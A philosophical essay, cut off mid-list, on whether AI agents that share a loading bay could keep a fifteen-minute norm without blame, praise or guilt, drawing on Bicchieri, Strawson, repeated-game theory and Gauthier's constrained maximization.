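# Do artificial agents that keep moral norms need blame and praise?

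## The question and its terms

Groups of people rely largely on informal rules, such as keeping promises, waiting one's turn, and taking no more than one's share. People who break such a rule are usually blamed and often feel guilty, and those who keep it at some sacrifice may be praised. Philosophers disagree about how much the rules depend on blame and guilt. Some think an agent needs only to find the best means to its ends, because those means will include keeping the rules often enough. Others think the rules hold only among agents who blame and praise one another, feel guilt, and respond when others blame them. The disagreement matters in practice for artificial agents, which can plan but may have no feelings.

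In a small example, ten delivery agents share one loading bay behind a shopping street. Each agent is an AI system, built by a different owner, that steers a van and plans its round. The norm at the bay is to leave after fifteen minutes. No law or contract mentions this limit. An agent that overstays can unload more parcels per trip, but it holds up the queue. If all ten overstay, each loses more from the delays than it gains from the extra unloading. What would it take for these agents to keep the norm?

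### Means, ends and selfishness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), an agent is instrumentally rational insofar as it adopts suitable means to its ends. A more demanding version requires the best available means. In decision theory's account of this, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe in *Practical Reason*, the agent considers all its ends together and picks the action with the highest expected utility. To work this out, it scores each possible outcome by how well it serves those ends and weights the score by how likely it thinks the outcome is. For example, a person may give up leisure for a career, and a delivery agent may drop one parcel to save three.

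None of this determines what the agents' ends are. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, wrote that no existing software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. So the ends at the bay come from ten companies, one of which might be a charity that carries insulin to housebound patients. Its agent would have an entirely unselfish end but would still gain by overstaying, because more time at the bay would let it reach more patients. An agent can therefore defect, meaning gain by breaking a cooperative norm that others keep, without being selfish.

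The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, brings out how much depends on the ends by holding one situation fixed and varying only what the agent wants. The situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two parties each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Shrink the bay to two agents, count leaving on time as cooperation and overstaying as defection, and her four rankings of the outcomes look like this:

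| What the agent wants | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own material gain | It overstays, the other leaves | Both leave | Both overstay | It leaves, the other overstays |
| The other's good as well as its own | Both leave | Both overstay | It leaves, the other overstays | It overstays, the other leaves |
| Only the other's good | It leaves, the other overstays | Both leave | Both overstay | It overstays, the other leaves |
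| To follow a cooperative norm that others follow | Both leave | Both overstay | It overstays, the other leaves | It leaves, the other overstays |

All four agents can be instrumentally rational, meaning that they choose the best means to their ends. The first overstays whatever it expects the other to do. The pure altruist in the third row (Bicchieri assumes it believes the other party is narrowly self-interested) leaves on time whatever it expects. The remaining two leave if they expect the other to leave, and they differ only in whether they would rather be the one who cheats or the one who loses out if only one party overstays. Knowing that an agent is instrumentally rational is therefore little help in predicting what it will do at the bay.

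Philosophers also worry about instrumental rationality because some of them hold that it is the whole of practical rationality. If they are right, an agent that breaks a moral norm because keeping it would not serve its ends makes no mistake in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acting coherently from having a reason to act. A madman who wants a nuclear war, and knows that a certain button will start one, acts coherently in pressing it. Theories that base reasons on desires imply that he also has a reason to press it, while theories that base reasons on what is valuable presumably imply that he does not. Similarly, an overstay may fit an agent's ends and still be something the agent ought not to do.

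### What makes the fifteen-minute rule a social norm

Bicchieri's definition of a social norm is the one to work with here. Take a rule, a population, and a type of situation in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of it meets two conditions:

1. Each member knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
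2. Each member prefers to follow the rule in those situations, provided that (a) it believes enough others follow the rule, and (b) it believes enough others expect it to follow the rule and, in some cases, may also reward or punish it.

Bicchieri calls (a), beliefs about what others do, empirical expectations, and (b), beliefs about what others think one *should* do, normative expectations. "Should" here means an obligation, not just prudence. An agent at the bay meets the conditions if it knows about the fifteen-minute limit and prefers to leave on time as long as it believes that most of the others leave on time and think it should too.

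The preference in condition 2 is conditional, so a norm can exist without anyone following it. Suppose nine of the ten agents would leave on time if they expected the rest to, but after a bad week none of them expects it. The norm still exists, even though nobody now follows it. A norm can also influence people who are never seen following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them in debt by offering help. Nobody was seen returning favours, but only a norm of returning them explains why the Ik worked at night.

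Bicchieri's definition refers to beliefs and preferences, but it does not seem to restrict norms to creatures with a conscious mental life. She presents it as a rational reconstruction, not a description of people's actual thoughts. People often follow norms automatically, and she allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions that show only when something upsets them. The reconstruction does require behaviour to change in predictable ways when expectations change. A delivery agent whose departures track its estimates of what the other nine do, and of what they demand, would seem to meet this requirement. An agent that leaves because its owner wired in a fifteen-minute timer complies with the rule but does not follow it as a social norm.

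Conventions differ from social norms in the problem they solve. Suppose the vans enter the bay from the left. An agent whose only goal is to avoid a collision then gains nothing by entering from the right. In a convention of this sort, knowing what others do is reason enough to go along. That isn't enough for the fifteen-minute rule, because the more reliably the others leave, the easier it is to stay, and an agent that pursues only its own gain will stay. The boundary between the two can blur, since a van that enters from the wrong side also blocks everyone else. Bicchieri observes that when a breach harms third parties, as reckless driving does, people start to condemn it, and the convention may become a full social norm.

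In her scheme, people are committed to a moral rule unconditionally. Most people would refuse to kill even where killing was common and nobody expected restraint, but few would keep leaving the bay on time for months while nine others did not. She concedes in a note that even unconditional commitments can give way, and cites the testimony of concentration-camp survivors. Whether a rule is moral or social depends on the attitude people take to it, so the same rule may be moral for one person and social for another. Much of what people ordinarily call moral counts as social in this scheme, including norms of fairness, reciprocity and promise-keeping, and the fifteen-minute rule is a minor norm of this kind.

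Other definitions would prejudge the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate or forbidden, and adds that social sanctions typically sustain the resulting behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosophers Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood go further and hold that a practice is a norm only if it makes people accountable, putting them in a position to praise and blame one another. On their account, agents that never blame could have shared habits but no norms, which would settle the question without any study of the agents. Bicchieri's definition mentions sanctions only as an option and does not mention blame. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, argues that it reverses the order of explanation by building norms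 out of individuals' attitudes and preferences, but it does leave open whether agents that keep norms need blame and praise.

### Strawson on resentment and good will

The usual starting point for discussing blame, praise and guilt is *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture that the British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy in May 1962 (Strawson, 1962). Its official topic was whether blame and punishment make sense if prior causes determine every action. To answer, Strawson turned from the metaphysics to what people feel when others treat them well or badly.

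If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much when he does it by accident while trying to help you as when he does it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Likewise, a benefit calls for gratitude if someone meant it for you, but not if it was a side effect of his other plans. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that an action shows, beyond the harm or benefit it does. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They reflect a demand that others show us some regard, and he held that making this demand simply consists in being prone to these attitudes when others flout it.

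The reactive attitudes come in three kinds. People feel resentment and gratitude on their own behalf, and indignation and disapproval on behalf of others. The self-directed attitudes are guilt, remorse and a sense of obligation. If human dispatchers ran the vans, all three kinds would arise at the bay. The dispatcher whose van was stuck in the queue would resent the rival who was overstaying, a shopkeeper looking on would be indignant for her, and the rival, if he had a conscience, would feel guilty. Hieronymi's commentary, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, covers all three kinds with one formula: a reactive attitude is x's reaction to what x takes to be the quality of y's will towards z. The attitude is resentment or gratitude when x and z are the same person, guilt when x and y are the same, and indignation when all three are different people.

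Strawson thought that human beings have all three kinds of reactive attitude or none. Someone who resented every slight to himself and felt nothing at slights to others would be a kind of moral solipsist, and Strawson doubted that such a person was more than barely conceivable. This claim is about human nature, and it may not hold for systems that engineers assemble part by part. The concept of a reactive attitude is also imprecise. Jonathan Bennett, who was sympathetic to Strawson's account, tried to analyse the concept more precisely and reported that he had failed, and Strawson declined to try.

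Resentment can lapse in two ways. The offender may have an excuse, for example that he did not know, that somebody pushed him, or that he had no alternative. An excuse removes the ground for resenting this act but leaves him as answerable as before for the next one. Alternatively, something about the offender may make him an unsuitable target of resentment, either altogether or for a time, as when he is a small child, is deluded, or behaves compulsively. Philosophers now call this an exemption. A delivery agent that overstays because a lorry has blocked the exit may have an excuse. One whose software contains no representation of other users seems a better candidate for exemption.

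When we exempt someone, we move from what Strawson called the participant attitude to the objective attitude. Taking the participant attitude means dealing with another person as someone we can resent, thank, forgive or argue with. Taking the objective attitude means seeing the person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. People sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or to rest from the strain of involvement. Strawson doubted that they could keep it up for long, let alone give up the reactive attitudes for good. Hieronymi's book counts frustration and disappointment among the objective attitudes, so a dispatcher who swears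 at a stalled van may be frustrated with it without resenting it.

### A fine without a grudge, and a grudge without a fine

Blame is a negative response to someone for a wrong, whether or not the blamer expresses it. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm or a reward for keeping one. An angry reprimand is both blame and a sanction, so the two are easy to confuse.

Sanctions and blame can each occur without the other. Suppose the bay's landlord installs a camera and charges forty euros for every overstay. One company works out that its extra deliveries are worth sixty, so it overstays every day and pays every invoice on time. The landlord is glad of the income, and the other companies have learned to plan around the overstays. The company is sanctioned, but nobody minds or blames anyone. Now suppose there is no camera, and a dispatcher misses a delivery slot because a rival told his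 agent to stay on and let the queue wait. She blames him and resents it bitterly, but she says and does nothing. There is no sanction, because the rival loses nothing and never finds out.

This difference is central to Strawson's lecture. The philosophers he called optimists defended blame and punishment on the ground that they regulate behaviour in desirable ways. He agreed that they do, but thought the optimists had overlooked that these practices also *express* our attitudes. On his account, indignation brings a partial withdrawal of good will, and with it a readiness to see the offender suffer some penalty, while guilt brings a readiness to accept the penalty as deserved. In human life a penalty for a moral wrong therefore tends to have blame behind it, and the forty-euro invoice is unusual in having none.

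Bicchieri makes a related distinction between knowing that violations bring punishment and recognising the punishment as legitimate. The company that pays the forty euros can predict the charge exactly without thinking it deserves to be charged. She lists three reasons for keeping a norm: fear of sanctions, a wish to please those who expect compliance, and acceptance of their expectations as reasonable. Sanctions don't influence someone who complies for the third reason. On her account, guilt and resentment signal that the parties accept such expectations, but people comply because of the acceptance, not the guilt. An account on which guilt itself motivates compliance would give it a much larger role.

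### Nine questions in place of one

The question of whether artificial agents need blame and praise leaves open what relation an agent must have to these attitudes and what it would need them for.

An agent might *hold* reactive attitudes, resenting an overstay or feeling guilty about its own. It might *respond* to the attitudes of others, leaving earlier after a complaint without resenting anything itself. Or it might be a *proper target* of them, so that resenting it is fitting as well as effective. A dog responds to an angry voice, though few people think it deserves indignation. Strawson noted that young children only gradually become capable of holding these attitudes and of being their objects, and that parents treat them with a shifting mixture of the participant and objective stances.

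What the attitudes are needed for also varies. Complying means only behaving as the norm requires, for whatever reason. A norm is stable in a group if it survives temptation, mistakes and newcomers. And to count as a moral agent is to be the sort of thing that can do wrong, and perhaps bear responsibility for it. Crossing the two distinctions gives nine questions:

| | To comply | To keep the norm stable in the group | To count as a moral agent |
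|---|---|---|---|
| **Holding the attitudes** | Must an agent be capable of guilt in order to leave after fifteen minutes? | Must some of the ten resent overstayers if the norm is to last? | Is an agent that resents nothing and regrets nothing outside morality? |
| **Responding to the attitudes of others** | Must complaints move an agent, or will a timer do? | Does the norm last only if blame changes what overstayers do next? | Must a moral agent be able to meet blame with an excuse, an apology or better conduct? |
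| **Being a proper target of them** | Does it affect an agent's conduct whether anyone is right to resent it? | Does the norm weaken if everyone regards overstayers as faulty equipment? | Is being open to fitting blame simply what moral agency is? |

The answers can differ from cell to cell. Compliance concerns one agent at a time, while stability concerns the group, and Bicchieri requires only that *enough* members of a population have the right preferences and expectations. An agent with no attitudes might leave on time in a bay where the indignation of human dispatchers sustains the rule. The group may therefore need indignation even if some agents in it are incapable of it. Good conduct also does not settle whether something is a moral agent. Strawson held that we stop seeing a person who is wholly impervious to guilt and obligation as a member of the moral community, however he behaves.

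*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) divides the literature on the right-hand column into two camps. Deborah Johnson, whom Behdadi and Munthe take as a main proponent of the "standard" view, requires that an agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states make up a reason for acting and directly cause what it does. The functionalists Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system interact with its surroundings, be able to change itself without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it changes in response to its interactions. A delivery agent that learns from its rounds might well meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions but not Johnson's.

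Blame enters that debate through an argument that moral agents must be conscious. According to this argument, praise and blame work through shame, remorse and pride, so they are pointless when directed at something that has no awareness. Behdadi and Munthe record two replies. The first is that a moral agent need not be morally responsible, so the conditions for blame are not conditions for agency. The second accepts the link between agency and responsibility but denies that blaming makes sense only when its target is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of what moral agency consists in with the question of how far people should include artificial systems in practices such as holding someone responsible.

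That proposal bears on whom it is reasonable to resent at the bay. Bicchieri remarks that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer but reasonable to resent the seller who should have known about the defect and disclosed it. A delivery agent is harder to place than either because it plans and adjusts, unlike the computer in her example, but its owner sets its goals. Even if the agent is not a fit object of resentment, a dispatcher stuck behind an overstaying van may reasonably resent the company that told the agent to stay, or the developers who never gave it any information about the queue.

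## Norm-keeping by purely instrumental agents in repeated dealings

Even if none of the ten agents at the loading bay can feel resentment or guilt, and each wants only to deliver as many of its own parcels as possible, they may still keep the fifteen-minute rule. They may do so if they expect to meet again and if overstaying today would lose them enough deliveries later. Game theorists have worked out fairly exactly when that loss is large enough.

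Two of the agents meet once, in a Prisoner's Dilemma like Bicchieri's. The table shows how many extra parcels each agent delivers, with A's number first. The temptation to cheat is a little stronger than in her example, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4.

| | B leaves on time | B overstays |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves on time** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overstays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B leaves on time, A gets 5 by overstaying and 3 by leaving. If B overstays, A gets 1 by overstaying and nothing by leaving. So A does better by overstaying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore overstay and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both left on time.

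In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) calls it hopeless to try to prove that rational agents would cooperate even here, though many scholars have tried. The payoffs already include everything an agent cares about, including any concern for the other, so writing 5 against 3 just means that A would overstay if it knew that B was going to leave. Binmore sees no paradox in rational agents failing to cooperate, because a single round lacks the conditions that rational cooperation needs.

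### The threat to stop cooperating

Now suppose the two meet every day, with no fixed last day. An agent usually gives a parcel delivered tomorrow less weight than one delivered today, partly because the dealings might end overnight. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this weight. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes tomorrow, δ² if it comes the day after, and so on.

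Suppose both agents follow a strategy known as grim trigger: leave on time until the other overstays, then overstay every day for ever. Write T for the temptation payoff (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3) and P for the payoff of mutual defection (1). If A keeps the rule, it gets R every day, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ).

If A overstays today, it gets T once and P on every later day, which is worth

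T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ).

Keeping the rule is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

This is a low threshold. If δ is simply the chance of meeting again, 0.5 means that the agents will meet only once more on average.

The calculation assumes that B notices every overstay. But vans run late for many reasons, so suppose B notices only with probability q and otherwise carries on as before. One overstay gains A T−R today. With probability q it also costs A R−P on every later day, a stream worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. A therefore keeps the rule if

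T−R ≤ qδ(R−P)/(1−δ).

With these payoffs both differences are 2, and the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1+q). When B notices every overstay, the threshold is 0.5, as before. When B notices one overstay in ten, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the agents must expect an average of ten further meetings instead of one.

A doesn't need anger to carry out the threat. Once A expects B to overstay from then on, overstaying is also A's best reply, so an agent that cares only about parcels will follow through. The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, notes that many milder punishments can sustain cooperation too. With δ at 0.9 and every overstay noticed, two days of mutual overstaying after each breach are enough, because the offender loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 and gains only 2 from the breach.

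Guilt plays no part in models where agents learn to share fairly because it pays. *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) reports an objection to such models from the philosopher D'Arms. If they were right, people who demanded more than half would not need guilt, since noticing the lost returns should be enough. D'Arms took this as evidence that the models leave out something important about human morality. Someone building delivery agents might welcome the same result, because the agents could then do without guilt.

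### The folk theorem and morality as an equilibrium

The result for two agents is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because several game theorists found it independently in the early 1950s. The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. If the players are patient enough, expect their dealings to go on indefinitely, and can see what the others do, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. At the bay that payoff is 1, because an agent that always overstays gets at least 1 whatever the other does.

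Later versions of the folk theorem require weaker assumptions. According to Skyrms, James Friedman showed in 1971 that the game need not be the same each time, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved versions in 1994 for players who see only a noisy public signal of what everyone did.

Binmore builds a theory of morality on the theorem. He treats a society's moral code as a set of shared understandings that lets people coordinate on one of many possible equilibria. Where people's goals conflict and no outsider enforces the rules, only equilibria can last, because only equilibria are self-policing. Police and judges do not change this, since they too are players who will keep doing their jobs only if it suits them. Binmore credits the basic idea to David Hume, who wrote that he could do someone a service without any real kindness because he foresaw that the other person would return it.

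Binmore's theory covers the charity's insulin van as well as any other, because his players may have any goals that they pursue consistently. But the theory does limit which moral demands are reasonable. On Seabright's (2006) reading of Binmore, an action can be defended as an ethical recommendation only if it fits a self-enforcing pattern, which rules out recommending that someone disarm alone and hope that others follow.

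In one of Binmore's examples, vampire bats, which can starve after a few nights without blood, feed roostmates that have fed them before. In another, diamond traders in Antwerp hand stones to one another without written contracts, and the market shuts out anyone suspected of cheating. Hunter-gatherers, a third example, share meat on fairly equal terms but secretly hoard food when they think they can get away with it. They mostly comply, he says, because the others would punish them otherwise. Most of the punishments are very small, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away. To an agent without feelings, a gruff greeting would matter only as a sign that others might cooperate less with it later.

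The laboratory evidence is disputed. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. Two independent surveys of experiments on related games, in which players can pay into a common fund, found that about 90 per cent ended up paying nothing. Binmore argues that people arrive with habits suited to everyday life, where they will meet again, and drop them as they learn that the laboratory is different. The economist Herbert Gintis, in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that evolution has given people emotions that dispose them to reciprocate even when it does not serve their own interests. If Gintis is right, Binmore has misdescribed people, but the derivations would still hold for artificial agents that have no such emotions.

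### Reputation and the choice of partners

With ten agents at the bay, an agent that suffers from an overstay may not meet the offender again for some time. Suppose the agents meet in random pairs, so that any two meet on about one day in nine, and only the injured agent retaliates. The offender then faces retaliation on about one day in nine, which has the same effect as detection with q = 1/9, and the threshold for δ is 0.9. If the injured agent tells the other eight and they all retaliate, the offender faces retaliation every day and the threshold falls back to 0.5. Reputation therefore lets instrumental agents keep a norm with partners they seldom meet.

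Reputation deters cheating only if information about who cheated spreads well. In *Covenants and reputations* (2007), the philosopher Vanderschraaf studied a strategy he traces to Hume, which is to keep agreements only with those who have never cheated and have never dealt with a cheat. He proved that this strategy can be an equilibrium under ideal conditions. But when he simulated a community whose members could only pass on information privately, reputation did not effectively deter cheating. He concluded that Hobbes's and Hume's warnings against cheating are compelling only in a community structured enough to produce common knowledge, where everyone knows who cheated, knows that the others know, and so on. At the bay, a public log of departure times would come closer to common knowledge than private messages between vans.

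Agents may also be able to choose whom they deal with. Volkov describes network models in which profitable meetings make two agents more likely to meet again, so cooperators come to deal mostly with one another. An agent that loses its partners gets whatever payoff, X, it can find elsewhere. X then replaces P in the first condition, which becomes δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−X). If the other agents can keep an overstayer out of the bay altogether, X is 0 and the threshold is 0.4. If the overstayer can drive to the next street and find a partner that trusts it at once, X is 3 and the threshold is 1, which no agent that discounts the future at all can reach. Partner choice can therefore weaken a norm as easily as strengthen it, because cheats may be able to find new partners.

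### Last days, hidden acts, crowds and new names

Suppose the bay's lease ends on a date that everyone knows. On the last day, overstaying cannot affect any later dealings, so both agents overstay. Because they will do so however they behaved the day before, neither gains anything by leaving on time that day either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. People do not behave like this. Skyrms describes an experiment at the RAND Corporation in 1950 in which two people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. They both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. The mathematician John Nash commented that a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through properly.

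Skyrms gives three ways cooperation can survive even when the players know when their dealings will end. The players may be unable to handle strategies complicated enough to exploit the known end. They may be content with a strategy that is nearly the best. (Against grim trigger over a hundred days, cheating on the last day adds only 2 parcels, or 0.02 a day.) Or they may be unsure what the other player wants or how it reasons. The first is little help at the bay, because software that plans delivery rounds can easily count to a hundred. The other two depend on how strictly the agents optimise and what they know about each other, and both can still allow cheating near the end.

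Hidden breaches are a more basic problem. If q is 0, the right-hand side of the condition is also 0, and keeping the rule isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is. Volkov gives the example of a visitor to a new café who could eat and leave without paying, but pays anyway. Most people think that a moral norm applies just as much when nobody is looking, but an instrumental agent has no reason to keep it then unless it happens to want to. Designers can make breaches easier to detect, since a van, unlike a diner, can record its every movement, but the problem remains for harms that no log captures.

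Cooperation is also harder to sustain in large groups. Suppose each agent overstays by accident on one day in a hundred, and a single overstay sets off grim trigger for everybody. Cooperation then lasts about fifty days on average between two agents and about ten days among ten, while among a thousand it would almost certainly end on the first day. Milder punishments help. Punishing only the culprit also helps, but the group must be able to identify that agent and hurt it without hurting everyone else.

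Artificial agents can also come back under a new name more easily than people can. An overstayer that can return the next morning as a trusted newcomer escapes punishment. The others could respond by putting every newcomer on probation. With δ at 0.9, the two days of mutual overstaying that deterred a known offender would also deter one that planned to change its name, but honest newcomers would have to serve them too. A company could similarly let one copy of an agent overstay while another kept a clean record. Holding the company responsible for all its copies would deal with this, unless it could cheaply register a new company.

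Binmore (2006) offers a model in which fair play does not depend on the players' identities. Eight employers each publicly post a high or a low wage. Nine workers compete anonymously for the jobs, and a worker on a high wage can either work hard or shirk. Each player has a one-in-eight chance of being what Binmore calls a robot, which returns good treatment until it sees anyone deviate, then stops for good. The other players pursue their own gain. Shirking is worth 0.1 to a worker, but if the cheated employer is a robot, it will post a low wage next time, and high wages will end for everyone. That risk is enough to sustain an equilibrium in which everyone plays fair until the final period.

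A shirker could not escape the consequences here by taking a new name, because the whole market suffers. However, one mistake could also end high wages for everyone, and a worker about to leave the market has little to lose by shirking. The high-wage result also depends on the robots, because without them every equilibrium of this finite game has low wages. So the self-interested players behave well only because some of the others might not be calculating their own gain.

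### Bad norms that sustain themselves

The folk theorem allows too many equilibria to be a theory of good conduct. Skyrms points out that always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and there are unfair equilibria between that and full cooperation. Suppose the custom at the bay lets A overstay every second day while B must always leave on time, and any departure from the custom sets off grim trigger. A then averages 4 parcels a day and B averages 1.5, which is still more than the 1 B would get if the custom collapsed. If δ is at least 0.85, neither agent can gain by breaking the custom.

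Binmore accepts that there are many equilibria, and thinks that fairness evolved as a way to choose among them. In his account, fairness norms only help to settle the balance of power and do not override it. He compares them to driving on the left or the right, where having one rule for everyone matters more than which rule it is. He also explains why bad equilibria are hard to leave. Where nearly everyone is corrupt, any one offender is unlikely to be punished, so even a severe penalty deters few people. An instrumental agent would keep an unfair custom as reliably as a fair one, and for the same reasons. If people want it to keep only fair customs, they have to give it ends that favour those customs or arrange its incentives accordingly.

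### Gaus on starting and scaling

Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), devoted a chapter to what he called the failure of instrumentalism. In his *Précis* of the book, he wrote that the instrumentalist analysis of the problem of social cooperation is correct but that "its solution fails". Lister (2011), in a review also titled *The Order of Public Reason*, summarises two of the reasons. Agents concerned only with their own ends cannot reason their way to a stable order, and accounts that seem to work on a small scale show little promise in large and diverse societies.

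The difficulty of starting is visible in the repeated game itself. Let δ be 0.8 and let each agent choose once and for all between grim trigger and always overstaying. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives this table:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always overstays |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **A always overstays** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists call a game like this a stag hunt. Each agent does best by doing what the other does, so if both begin by overstaying, neither has a reason to change alone. Binmore explains why talking may not help. A gains if B plays grim trigger, whether A plans to cooperate (15 instead of 4) or to overstay (9 instead of 5). A will therefore promise to cooperate in either case, so B learns nothing from the promise.

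Two agents do not need much trust to begin, though. If A thinks there is a chance p that B will play grim trigger, cooperating is worth 15p + 4(1−p) and overstaying is worth 9p + 5(1−p). Cooperating is at least as good once p reaches 1/7. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the group grows. Suppose the same payoffs apply to all ten agents, but one overstayer is enough to ruin cooperation for the rest. Each agent must then see at least a one-in-seven chance that all nine others will cooperate. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 81 per cent sure of each. With a hundred agents, it must be 98 per cent sure. The number of agents therefore affects how hard it is to begin, which connects Gaus's two objections.

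Evidence that Binmore himself cites also supports the worry about scale. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger found that the Orma of East Africa contributed generously in a common-fund game, which her assistants likened to village collections for projects such as schools. Villagers enforce those collections strictly, but she reported that similar national and cross-regional collections are corrupt. Binmore argues that people in a small community can watch their neighbours with almost no effort, and that those who fail to shun an offender risk being shunned themselves. Both points are harder to apply to a city of strangers.

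Gaus's explanation is that evolution, mostly cultural, produced people who follow rules even against their own ends and who punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Nobody had to reason their way into being like this. Developers could build such agents directly, but those agents would no longer be purely instrumental. With instrumental agents, developers might at least solve the problem of starting by launching all ten with the same strategy and good evidence that the others have it. The ten companies would still have to agree to this, and each would have to resist changing its own agent later.

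### Moehler's narrower claim

Like Gaus, Moehler (2013), in *The scope of instrumental morality*, doubts that purely instrumental agents could establish and maintain ordinary social morality. He also largely accepts Gaus's criticism of theories that revise the idea of rationality, such as David Gauthier's constrained maximization, in which agents adopt a disposition to keep agreements with others who share it. But he thinks Gaus tested instrumental morality on the wrong cases. Gaus was explaining societies whose members share many moral ideals, while instrumental morality is meant for disputes that shared ideals cannot settle, where the parties have only an end in common.

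Moehler limits these disputes to cases where the parties have tried and failed to settle the matter by their own moral standards, by existing conventions and through a third party. They also cannot walk away, and might turn to destructive action if nothing is settled, but they still share an interest in lasting peace. He argues that rational agents who did not know how strong they would be in future disputes would agree on one rule. Each party must let its opponents start from at least a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and the parties divide the rest according to bargaining power.

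A rough equivalent at the bay would be a quarrel between the insulin charity and a fish wholesaler over the only morning slot. They disagree about whose cargo matters more, and both have rejected the landlord's ruling, but neither wants a feud that closes the bay. Moehler's rule would guarantee each of them enough time to stay in business and leave the rest to bargaining. He adds that institutions would have to support the rule and people would have to agree to it, because it need not rest on any shared moral sense. Moehler's later statement of this kind of contractarianism also assumes that the parties are equal enough to threaten one another. A wholesaler that could shut the charity out without losing anything would have much less reason to agree.

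This gives instrumental morality a real but limited role. Moehler also claims that within these limits compliance is no longer a problem, because the rule requires so little that keeping it is always in an agent's interest. Much of this follows from his assumption that agents value long-term peace more than anything they could win in a single dispute, so they would never give up peace to win one. But an agent that values peace this highly could still find a breach that nobody would notice and that would leave the peace intact. It would then have no instrumental reason to keep the rule.

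## Whether an instrumental agent can commit itself to a norm

Repeated dealings give an agent no reason to keep a norm when nobody would notice or punish a breach. Suppose the bay closes for good tonight, and agents A and B agree to share the last slots, with B leaving on time now and A leaving on time an hour later. Once B has left, A can get 5 by overstaying or 3 by leaving, and the two will never meet again. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the argument for overstaying to a character he called the Foole, who thought it reasonable to break an agreement once the other side had kept it and there was nothing more to gain.

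The Foole's reasoning also harms those who accept it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains, the party that moves first can foresee the breach, so it will not perform either. B overstays, A does too, and each gets 1 instead of 3. A would therefore gain if it could become an agent that leaves on time after B has left, and if B could recognize this.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

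The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would become that kind of agent. He contrasted two ways of choosing. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility for itself. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair joint plan as long as it expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. Otherwise, it chooses like a straightforward maximizer. McClennen notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that Gauthier also had a distinctive view of which plans are fair, but at the bay the fair plan is obviously for both to leave on time.

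As Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, a constrained maximizer, by definition, compares cooperating with what it would get if both parties defected, and ignores what it would get by defecting alone. Suppose A thinks there is a chance x that B will leave on time. Leaving is then worth 3x to A, and mutual overstaying is worth 1, so A leaves if x is above 1/3. Overstaying would be worth 5x + (1−x), which is more than 3x whatever x is, but A ignores this.

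An agent has a reason to choose like this if every agent can see which type the others are. Two constrained maximizers then get 3 each. If either party is a straightforward maximizer, both get 1, because a constrained maximizer does not let itself be exploited. Being a constrained maximizer is therefore never worse than being a straightforward one, and sometimes better.

### How well agents must read one another

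Agents can seldom see each other's dispositions this clearly, so Gauthier also worked out how much error his argument can tolerate. He set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being the one exploited at 0. The other symbols are:

- u'' is the payoff to each when both cooperate.
- u' is the payoff to each when both defect, with 0 < u' < u'' < 1.
- r is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is a constrained maximizer.
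- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that, when the two types meet, the constrained maximizer mistakes the other for one of its own kind while the other recognises it and exploits it.

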